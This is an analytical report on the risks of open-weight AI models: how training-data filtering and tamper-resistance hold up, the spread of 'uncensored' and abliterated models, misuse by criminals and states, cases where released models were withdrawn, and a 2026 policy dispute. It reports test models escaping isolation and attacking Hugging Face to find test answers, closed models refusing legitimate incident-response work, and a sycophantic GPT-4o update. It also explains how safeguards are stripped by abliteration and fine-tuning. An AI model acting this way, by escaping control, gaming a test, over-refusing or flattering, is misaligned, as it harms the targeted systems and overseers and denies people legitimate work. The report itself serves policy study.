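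### Larger and multimodal models

None of these experiments covers a multimodal model or one near a trillion parameters.

| Experiment | Largest model | Data type | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Text | Facts related to biological threats |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Text | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Protein sequences | Viral proteins |
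| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Text | Medicine |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Text | Medicine |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Text | Biology |

The experiments also define recovery differently, so the token counts are comparable only within each experiment. Undoing document filtering took 0.10 million tokens in one case and at least 85 million in another.

It is therefore hard to predict what an attack on a filtered version of Inkling would cost. The rule of thumb for training computation gives a rough range. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about

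6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The same attack on Inkling, which has 41 billion active parameters, would take about six times as many operations for the same text and cost around $300 at the same rate. But Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, and if an attacker had to use the same fraction of the original training data as in the smaller experiment (0.055%), the attack would take 25 billion tokens and cost about $24,000. Neither estimate accounts for the difficulty of spreading such a large model over many chips.

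The results conflict on which end of the range is more likely. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller fraction of their training data to recover. Glarou and Jaggi found that the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as their models grew. In the protein models, however, the fraction increased with size. If the higher estimate is right, the main obstacle would be finding 25 billion tokens of relevant text, since a well-funded group could easily afford $24,000.

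Evidence from commercial models is limited and less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of training-data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Muse Spark probably reached Meta's high-risk category for chemistry and biology despite some filtering. Neither case shows that careful filtering fails in large models, because developers rarely disclose what they removed or how thoroughly.

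Images and sound would make filtering harder. A word blocklist can't catch a diagram of laboratory equipment or a recorded lecture unless the developer first converts it to text. Users would also have another way to supply missing facts, such as photographing a textbook page. The experiments so far don't measure how serious these concerns are.

### What remains undemonstrated

Casper and colleagues identify 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which concern the strength of these safeguards. Most tests use fine-tuning, but people can also alter a model by pruning it (deleting some of its weights), merging it with another model, quantising it or distilling it. Researchers have not yet systematically tested these other methods as attacks on tamper-resistant models. Quantisation deserves particular attention because many people can run the largest models only in compressed form, so they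 could weaken a safeguard without intending to.

Casper and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether any safeguard can resist enough fine-tuning to be a real barrier to misuse. One that adds $50 to the cost could discourage someone acting on impulse, but not an organised group. The answer may depend largely on whether dangerous training data is hard to obtain, which no experiment has tested with real weapons material.

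Companies report little about using such methods. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only the documentation for gpt-oss described tests of harmful fine-tuning, although Thinking Machines has since reported them for Inkling. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed.

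Filtering training data has the best evidence of the available methods. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls careful selection of training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release. It still lists reliable unlearning as a research goal.

A model's size may also offer some protection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Z.AI, one of the framework's two developers, releases large open-weight models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument holds for the first person to remove a safeguard, but that person can publish the altered weights, and everyone else then needs only enough hardware to run them.

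## Misuse and defence observed after release

People have shared altered copies of open-weight models for years, so researchers can study what happens after a release as well as try to predict it. The record is longest for image generators.

### Image and voice generators

In August 2022 the British company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator small enough to run on a good home computer. People soon began fine-tuning it to depict specific people. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched the descriptions of models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 models made to depict identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. About 96% depicted women, some of whom were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

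Many of the models' descriptions suggested a sexual purpose, but they don't show what images people made with the models. The count also leaves out models that people made but didn't share.

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, counted 20,254 AI-made images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. Those images are direct evidence of crime, but a count from one forum doesn't measure how common such images are overall. Casper and colleagues, who draw on the foundation's later work and on *Deepfakes on Demand*, conclude that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

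There is much less evidence on cloned voices. In the best-known case, from January 2024, an automated call imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary election. The voice came from ElevenLabs, a closed service, which suspended the account responsible. Someone using an open voice model would have had no account to suspend, so the case is weak evidence about whether people misuse open or closed models more.

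The evidence from image generators applies only partly to models such as Inkling and Kimi K3, which accept images but output only text. People modify, share and privately use both kinds of model. But an abuse image is harmful in itself, whereas text usually does harm only when someone acts on it. An analyst who finds an abuse image also has evidence of a crime, while a scam email written by AI looks much like any other. Image generators also tend to be much smaller than language models, so more people can run and alter them at home. Their download figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people would misuse a model with a trillion parameters.

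### Counts of modified language models

Most researchers find modified language models by searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored". In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) used this method to find 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) by 9 September 2025. The repositories, which included multimodal models that output text, had 43.1 million recorded downloads.

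Sokhansanj tested whether such models had lost their safeguards by putting 50 mostly simple harmful requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied at least partly 80.0% of the time, and the unmodified ones 19.2%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion. The selection of the 20 models favoured large and recent ones, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

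The download figure is harder to interpret because it includes repeat downloads. A single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time. The leading open models that Lambert and Brand track in *The ATOM Report* had more than 3 billion between November 2023 and March 2026. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", which brings in models made for games and fiction.

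*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, gives a more recent count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The company collected 17,727 candidate repositories and used GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 classed 3,471 as original modified models and 8,164 as compressed copies, 52% of which came from three accounts. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

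During the study, people published about 89 original modified models a month until the end of October 2025. A free tool then reduced modifying a model to a single command, and the average rose to about 338 a month. The tool accounted for a little over half of the new models, and the remaining 155 or so a month had no recorded link to it. Some of their makers may have used the tool without mentioning it, but if most did not, other methods were spreading too.

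NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported on 31 May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one method, abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. These listings probably include many compressed copies of the same models.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) relied less on names. They mapped how 17,104 models and their training datasets derived from one another, and trained a program to infer which models lacked safeguards. For example, a model is likely to lack them if its developer fine-tuned an uncensored model on a dataset of harmful answers. The program classified 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of these and all were uncensored, so the true error rate is probably below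 4%.

However, their definition covers both models that lost their safeguards and models that never had any. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model they mention, is a base model without safety training, and people have downloaded it more than 19 million times. Many of these people probably wanted a starting point for their own fine-tuning. The figure of 11,598 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many models in the map lacked safeguards, but not of how many people set out to remove them.

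All these counts predate Kimi K3, Inkling and Muse Spark Open, and they mainly cover much smaller models. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion parameters. The counts show that people will quickly strip the safeguards from a model they can run at home, but far fewer people can run K3.

### What people build with them

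10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, and identified 1,643 applications that used or recommended a modified model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity and document-processing tools made up 16% each. The classifier labelled 411 (25%) of the applications explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 ambiguous. The malicious category covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include lawful pornography. Only nine repositories were dedicated malware generators.

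Few of the applications seem to have much of an audience. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a like, or about seven each on average. Stars don't measure damage, and people who use an application for crime have no reason to star it.

Lin and colleagues examined 188 finished AI applications from online directories. Of these, 52 ran on uncensored models, and the applications' uses broke the licences of at least 25.5% of the open models behind them. The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, mostly concerned with erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. This small number may understate misuse, because some experienced users were teaching newcomers to build their own versions of criminal chatbots, and a newcomer who succeeded would not need to buy one or post again.

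Other evidence is self-reported. NPR cites accounts on X that described making pornography with abliterated models, and a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI. These posts show interest, but people in extremist chat rooms have reasons to exaggerate, and none of the posts shows that a model made an attack possible.

### Criminals and states

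Criminals used both open and closed models from early on. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, lists four uncensored models behind these services. Two were open, and the other two were Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, older OpenAI models whose weights the company had never released. The OpenAI models were better at writing malicious code and phishing emails, so a criminal with access to them had little reason at the time to choose an open model.

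A few later cases involve states. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands while running. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. Analysts could identify the model because the malware contacted it through Hugging Face's servers. If the hackers had used a private copy of Qwen to help write an ordinary program, the analysts would probably have found no sign of the model.

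Researchers linked to China's army also revealed their own military use of Llama by choosing to publish papers about it.

Early reports of misuse can also be wrong. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study.

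The most detailed reports concern closed models and come from the companies that run them. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. Bengio and colleagues also say that much of the new evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks comes from security analyses by AI companies.

### Private servers open to the internet

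Outsiders can sometimes find private copies of open models that their owners have left unprotected. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published the results of 293 days of scanning for Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. They found about 175,000 machines in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly half had models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. At least 201 had instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards.

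Those 201 machines are about 0.1% of the total, but the scanners could read the instructions on only some machines and couldn't see what most people asked the models to do. The scan is stronger evidence that owners carelessly left servers unprotected than that people used them for crime. Unprotected servers do create another way to misuse open models, because a stranger can send requests at the owner's expense, and any investigation would lead first to the owner.

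### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case of an open model helping defenders began when OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with their safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. From 9 to 13 July 2026, they attacked Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test.

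Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort real alerts from noise, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. They first sent the logs to leading closed models through the providers' paid services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands.

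In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and writes that they "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Its AI agents reconstructed the attack, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. The logs and the credentials in them never left the company.

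Hugging Face's account is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate security work when it is urgent, and that an open model can be used instead. GLM-5.2 didn't stop the attack, which had ended by the time of the disclosure, but faster analysis lets a company learn sooner which passwords to replace. This is only one case, and Hugging Face has an interest in the lesson because its business depends on open models, though its account is specific and its conclusion modest. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, and says that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

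Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. Open weights are one remedy for unequal access. Another is for a closed provider to approve known security teams in advance and relax its filters for them. That would solve the problem of refusals, but the teams would still have to send their logs and passwords to another company.

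Not every victim could do what Hugging Face did. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a small organisation without data-centre chips could analyse such an attack. Another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers would run GLM-5.2 well enough. Many companies could afford these, but they would help only if someone had set them up before the attack.

The incident also shows that a model's safety does not depend only on whether it is open or closed. The attack came from closed models whose developer had turned off the safeguards. GLM-5.2 was useful to the defenders partly because it would process attack code, but it was also the strongest open model at hacking in June, and an attacker could have downloaded it as easily as Hugging Face did.

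### Safety research and patching

Open weights have also helped outside safety researchers. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent groups study a model close to the best of its time.

The same research can help people remove safeguards. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in each model's activations. When they suppressed that direction, the models stopped refusing. This was evidence that safety training can be shallow, and it gave later researchers a specific weakness to try to fix. It also became the basis of abliteration, the technique used to make thousands of the modified models on Hugging Face.

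Modified models also have lawful uses. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help catch criminals and aid cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said police could use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Both described possible uses, and nobody has counted how many people use modified models in these ways.

There is less evidence that open models have helped anyone repair software. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, automated systems fixed 43 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. Several teams published their systems as open source, but those systems relied largely on closed models. Hugging Face repaired the weaknesses that the OpenAI models had exploited, but it credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the attack and doesn't say that the model helped with the repairs.

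Security researchers cited by NPR thought that companies using closed models to find and fix flaws might keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. That seems right as long as open models trail closed ones by several months. It also means that closed models have so far provided most of the defensive benefit of patching, while open models have been most clearly useful for research and for work that closed models refuse to do.

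### Why published cases lean towards closed models

A closed provider can search its users' requests, ban the accounts it suspects and publish what it learned. When someone runs a model offline, the developer has no requests to search because, as The Strategist points out, there is no company server and no automated data collection. A host of an open model can keep records of its customers' requests, but a private user can avoid hosts.

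Identifying the model behind an attack can depend on the provider's records, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Hugging Face had a log of thousands of the attacker's actions but couldn't tell which model was behind them. The company said in its disclosure that the attacker might have used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to a Reuters report that Forlini cites, OpenAI had begun to see the signs in its systems only after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. If a criminal had run the same attack with a private copy of an open model, there would have been no provider records to check.

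A made-up example shows how far this can distort the totals. Suppose criminals misuse closed models 100 times and open models 300 times. If providers detect and publish 30% of the closed cases, while outsiders come across 2% of the open ones, the public record will contain

100 × 30% = 30 cases on closed models, and 300 × 2% = 6 cases on open ones.

Open models would account for three times as much misuse as closed models but a fifth as many reports. Nobody can correct the published figures for this difference in detection, because the real detection rates are unknown.

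The other kinds of evidence have blind spots of their own.

| Evidence | Misuse it can reveal | Misuse it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Closed providers' records | Requests sent to the provider's own models | Anything done with a private copy |
| Public models and applications | Tools that people choose to share | Tools that people keep for themselves |
| Analysis of malware | Programs that contact a model while running | Programs that someone wrote earlier with a model's help |
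| Forum posts | People who ask for help, advertise or boast | People who say nothing |
| Internet scans | Badly protected servers | Well-protected or offline machines |

Most of these methods catch careless people. None of them would detect a competent intelligence service running an open model on an isolated network, and a government might worry about that kind of user most.

It doesn't follow that there is a lot of hidden misuse. Criminals may well prefer closed models, which are stronger and need no special hardware, especially if their requests look harmless one at a time. Modified models are also less convenient to use than their download counts suggest. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one modified model among the 529 models on OpenRouter, so most people who wanted one had to run it themselves. Some of the figures on open models also overstate misuse, because they include copies,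 repeat downloads and models for fiction.

Commercial interests also affect which cases the public hears about, though this does not make the reports false. A provider of closed models chooses which cases to describe, and reporting an attack it disrupted is good publicity. Companies that sell AI security have reason to emphasise the threat from modified models.

A fairer comparison would start from crimes rather than models. Police could examine the computers they seize in fraud and hacking cases and record which open or closed models the suspects had used. The Internet Watch Foundation's counts come closer to this approach because its analysts start from the images they find. This is partly why the evidence so far is much firmer for image generators than for language models.

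## Cases of monitoring, correcting and withdrawing released models

A developer can't monitor private copies of its model, or correct or withdraw them if the model turns out to have a fault. The table compares what a company can do after launch with a closed model and with an open-weight one.

| Step after launch | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Log and review requests | Can cover all use | Covers only the developer's own service |
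| Ban an account | Cuts the user off, at least until they open another account | The user can go to another host or download a copy |
| Add a filter | Affects everyone at once | Affects only the developer's own service |
| Replace the model | Moves every user to the new version | Users decide whether to switch |
| Withdraw the model | Ends all access, unless someone has stolen the weights | Removes the developer's files but nobody else's |

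A developer that publishes weights keeps all five powers over its own servers. Moonshot, for example, can still ban people from its Kimi service. But the developer has none of these powers over other people's copies, except where a host has agreed to cooperate.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a repaired version, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept the fault.

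### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic used most of these powers within three weeks in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and, for selected security partners, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. It also began requiring customers to let it store their Fable data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 pm (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), and Kahn reported shortly after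 midnight that the models were off, so the withdrawal took at most seven hours.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a weakness. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to a weaker model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available to everyone again.

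The case shows that a closed developer can withdraw a model, add a filter and restore access to some customers before others. It is much weaker evidence that the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight K2 family, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is right, anyone who wanted the code could have got it from another model throughout the suspension.

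Anthropic says it had deployed the suspended model to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access within hours because of an order that the company called a misunderstanding. A business running its own copy of Inkling would have kept access. Publishing weights protects users from mistaken withdrawals because it makes all withdrawals impossible, including justified ones.

### How much time a withdrawal would have

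The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 TB on Hugging Face, according to Willison. In bits, a full copy is

1.56 trillion bytes × 8 = 12.48 trillion bits.

A data-centre connection might carry 10 gigabits per second, and a fast home or office connection 1 gigabit:

12.48 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,248 seconds, or about 21 minutes

12.48 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 12,480 seconds, or about 3.5 hours.

At 100 megabits per second, a more common home speed, the download would take about a day and a half. Real downloads can be slower, especially on release day, when many people are downloading the same files.

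Moonshot would therefore have had to notice a problem and delete the files within hours to keep K3 from spreading. Finding a problem usually takes much longer than acting on it, and Anthropic took up to seven hours just to switch off Fable 5 after receiving the order. In that time, someone could copy K3 twice over a 1-gigabit line.

People can preserve a model without downloading it. xlr8harder made the Inkling mirror within days of the release using Hugging Face's duplication feature, which copies a model from one part of the site to another. Only 25 people or programs downloaded the mirror in a month, which is unsurprising while the official files are still available. If Thinking Machines Lab deleted those files, the mirror would remain, and people would still have permission to use it because the Apache licence is irrevocable. Hugging Face could delete both the official files and the mirror,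 but not the copies on other people's machines.

### VibeVoice

In 2025 Microsoft tried to withdraw VibeVoice, an open model that turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers and can clone a voice from a recording. Microsoft released the model on 25 August. Eleven days later, it wrote on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It removed the code that generated speech and took down the larger of the two speech-generating models.

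A user had uploaded a copy of that model on 4 September, the day before Microsoft's notice. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror on Hugging Face, takes its files from that copy and includes the missing code, which volunteers had preserved. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which permitted all this. The files total 17.6 GB and take about two and a half minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. AEmotion Studio's software can compress the model to run in about 8 GB of memory, which many gaming computers have. An account called VibeVoice offers the same model in a form that works with Hugging Face's standard software.

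Microsoft's withdrawal was only partial. The smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, stayed available on the company's download page, although it can also clone voices. The company hasn't explained why it treated the two models differently or what misuse it had found. Removing the code and the online demonstration probably put off some casual users, but nobody has measured how many, and anyone willing to search could find a working copy.

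The copies may retain some protection. Microsoft built in an inaudible watermark and a spoken announcement that the recording is AI-generated. AEmotion Studio writes that Microsoft's protections are part of the weights and survive in its mirror. That may be true of the watermark and the announcement, but it can't be true of request logging, which it also lists, because a file of weights keeps no records. Casper and colleagues note that users can disable watermarks that depend on the software running the model, while those trained into the weights are harder to remove.

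Microsoft made a more convincing correction with its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released in December 2025. The model comes with 25 ready-made voices, and Microsoft doesn't publish the component users would need to add their own. ivanrdg's *VibeVoice*, a copy of the project's notes, gives the risk of deepfakes as one reason for restricting the voices. To imitate a particular person, a user would have to rebuild the missing component or, more simply, use the August model.

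### Other models removed from hosting sites

Copies have also outlasted other removals. In February 2023 Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later someone shared the weights through a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another. Meta sent removal requests, and GitHub took down a tool for downloading the weights, but the copies kept spreading. Meta had better grounds for complaint than a company that withdraws a model it released under Apache 2.0, because Meta's terms had forbidden redistribution.

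In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted its official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image generators, from Hugging Face and gave no public explanation. Software that downloaded the model from Runway's address stopped working until its developers switched it to a copy hosted elsewhere. The deletion mainly inconvenienced people who had been using the model openly.

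The hosting site can also start the removal. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues say that sites hosting large numbers of models struggle to identify the ones that break their rules.

Casper and colleagues describe methods that compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other. A hosting site could use them to find renamed copies of a withdrawn model among its public files. The methods wouldn't detect copies that people keep offline, because the site can't compare weights it doesn't have.

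### Corrections by outsiders

Outsiders can repair an open model without the developer's help. DeepSeek's R1 evaded questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese government, or answered them with official positions. Perplexity, an American AI search company, fine-tuned it to answer them and published the result as *R1 1776*. The company tested the new version on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human and AI judges, and reports that its reasoning and mathematics were as good as before. The model had 57,030 downloads in one month, and others have made 12 quantised versions.

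Microsoft then made a second correction, fine-tuning R1 on about 350,000 examples concerning blocked topics and 110,000 examples of safe behaviour (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*). On 3,300 prompts about sensitive subjects in 11 languages, Microsoft's version answered 99.3% and Perplexity's answered 99.1%. Microsoft says its version did 2.2 times as well as the original, which implies that R1 answered about 45%.

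On 320 risky requests, Microsoft's version also produced harmful content less than half as often as the original R1, and less often than Perplexity's version. When the researchers asked how to steal three kinds of car, both R1 and Perplexity's version explained methods that thieves had used. Microsoft's version declined to give instructions but still discussed known weaknesses. Perplexity had fixed the evasions it targeted but left R1's handling of harmful requests largely unchanged.

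The response rates are fairly persuasive because they differ so much from the original's. Microsoft's claim that its answers were 1.3 times as satisfactory as Perplexity's is less persuasive because Microsoft graded them with its own AI model.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have altered Fable 5 in this way. But a correction to an open model reaches only the people who choose it, so anyone who downloaded R1 from DeepSeek still got the original. What counts as a correction also depends on who makes it. Perplexity removed what it considered censorship, while the Chinese government might say that Perplexity had broken the model. People who strip the refusals from a model use the same freedom to modify it, and some of them also call the result a correction.

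### How long old versions stay in use

OpenRouter's records give some evidence that the original R1 stayed available longer than Microsoft's corrected version. According to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* (2025), the corrected version was listed from 21 April 2025, and no host has offered it through the site since 12 December 2025, less than eight months later. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* (2025) gives the original's release date as 20 January 2025, and hosts served it until 18 November 2026, nearly 22 months later.

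The uncorrected model therefore outlasted Microsoft's correction by about 11 months and lasted almost 18 months after DeepSeek published its own improved R1 in May 2025. The reason is probably commercial. A host needs a set of expensive chips for each large model it keeps ready, so it drops models that few customers request, and far more people had heard of DeepSeek R1 than of MAI-DS-R1.

These dates come from one marketplace and one family of models. They show only when the last host stopped, not how many people were still using R1 in its final months. No comparable record exists for private copies, because nobody has to report running one or switching it off.

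### What a developer can still do

A developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version. Some users will receive it with little effort because their software fetches the weights from the official address. Apple's MLX software, for example, gets Muse Spark Open directly from Hugging Face. Other users tie their software to one exact version, as the Inkling mirror does, so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. They will get the correction only if they hear about it and decide to update.

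The developer can also warn users, but it seldom knows who they are. Meta asked for contact details before it let people download Llama, so it had a list of the first recipients but not of anyone who got a copy from them. Developers of other models have to rely on public notices. A hospital that reads about a dangerous fault will probably replace the model, but someone who wants to exploit the fault has reason to keep it.

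Finally, the developer can ask hosts and download sites to act. Meta announced that Muse Spark Open was available from four download sites as well as its hosts on the day of its release. Most of them belong to well-known companies that would probably listen to a serious warning. Meta and Moonshot can also add safety duties, such as replacing a faulty version within a week, to the separate agreements that their licences require from large hosts. Neither is known to have done so. Thinking Machines Lab can't do this for Inkling because Inkling's licence requires no such agreement.

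### Does a model's size restore some control?

A model with a trillion parameters won't fit on an ordinary home computer, so most people who use one will go through a host, which can log requests, add filters and close accounts. On this argument, a developer loses less control by publishing a very large model than a small one, because most users will still reach the large model through a few companies.

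The argument is strongest for Kimi K3. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits each, so Moonshot has already compressed the weights, and shrinking them much further would reduce accuracy. The two 512 GB Mac Studios that run Muse Spark Open together have about 1 TB of memory. K3 would need at least three such machines, and probably four to leave room for long conversations.

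Muse Spark Open itself is a strong counterexample. Meta had it fix bugs in an iPhone app, add features and edit video on the two desktop computers, without sending anything to a host. For the editing, the model looked through the footage frame by frame. Two such computers are expensive for a household but not for a small business or a criminal group. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model would take up

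816 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 459 billion bytes, or 0.46 TB.

That would fit on one of the machines with little memory to spare, though perhaps with some loss of quality. The one-bit version of Inkling is even smaller, but less accurate.

People can also run K3 on chips rented by the hour, so most of the cost of running it privately becomes an hourly charge. The company that owns the chips knows who is paying, but it normally doesn't monitor what customers do on a rented machine, including what they ask the model. A developer who counts only the people with enough hardware at home will greatly underestimate how many can run the model privately.

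Hosts of open models may not monitor use closely even when they can. Anthropic says its 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 "carries real costs for us with customers", but customers who want Fable 5 have to accept it. If one of K3's hosts stored requests for a month, its customers could switch to another host and get the same model, often at the same price. Some hosts advertise that they don't keep requests. A person banned by one host can also try another, which may not know about the ban.

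Hosts probably handle most use of the largest models, so they could stop much casual misuse if they looked for it. They would be much less likely to detect misuse by a government agency or a well-funded criminal group running a model on its own machines. For a model of a given size, the hosts' share of use will tend to fall as desktop computers gain memory. Meta's release shows that this has already begun for models of around 800 billion parameters.

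## The dispute over restricting or testing open releases

Nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it, so a government that wants to limit the danger from one has to act before the weights are released. In July 2026, American AI companies argued publicly over whether governments should do this.

The launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July started the dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, which unsettled Silicon Valley. Four days later, reports emerged that US officials wanted to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists limits on government purchasing and security warnings among the options. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts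 trade with named foreign companies.

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and dozens of companies published an open letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and more than 200 companies and organisations have now done so. Anthropic has not signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 27 July.

### The industry letter

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. It argues that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one, and save the expensive closed models for the hardest problems. It also says that open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models, and that customers keep control of their data and avoid depending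 on a single supplier.

The signatories also argue on safety grounds that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can be breached, or can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The letter gives no example, but the suspension of Fable 5 in June is a good one.

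The letter's signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Released weights are beyond the developer's control, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories propose tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms", but this is not a sensible rule for open weights because developers cannot recall a model once someone has demonstrated the harm.

The comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. Programmers can read faulty code and find the line that needs changing, and most users eventually get the fix in an update. Nobody can find a model's flaws by reading its weights, and corrections to weights spread less reliably.

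### Anthropic's reply

Amodei writes that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He agrees with the letter that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may add to that risk. But stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about either danger, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

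Amodei proposes three other measures: keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter defends distillation as a common technique but accepts targeted rules against unlawful copying of closed models. Amodei says he wants targeted rules too.

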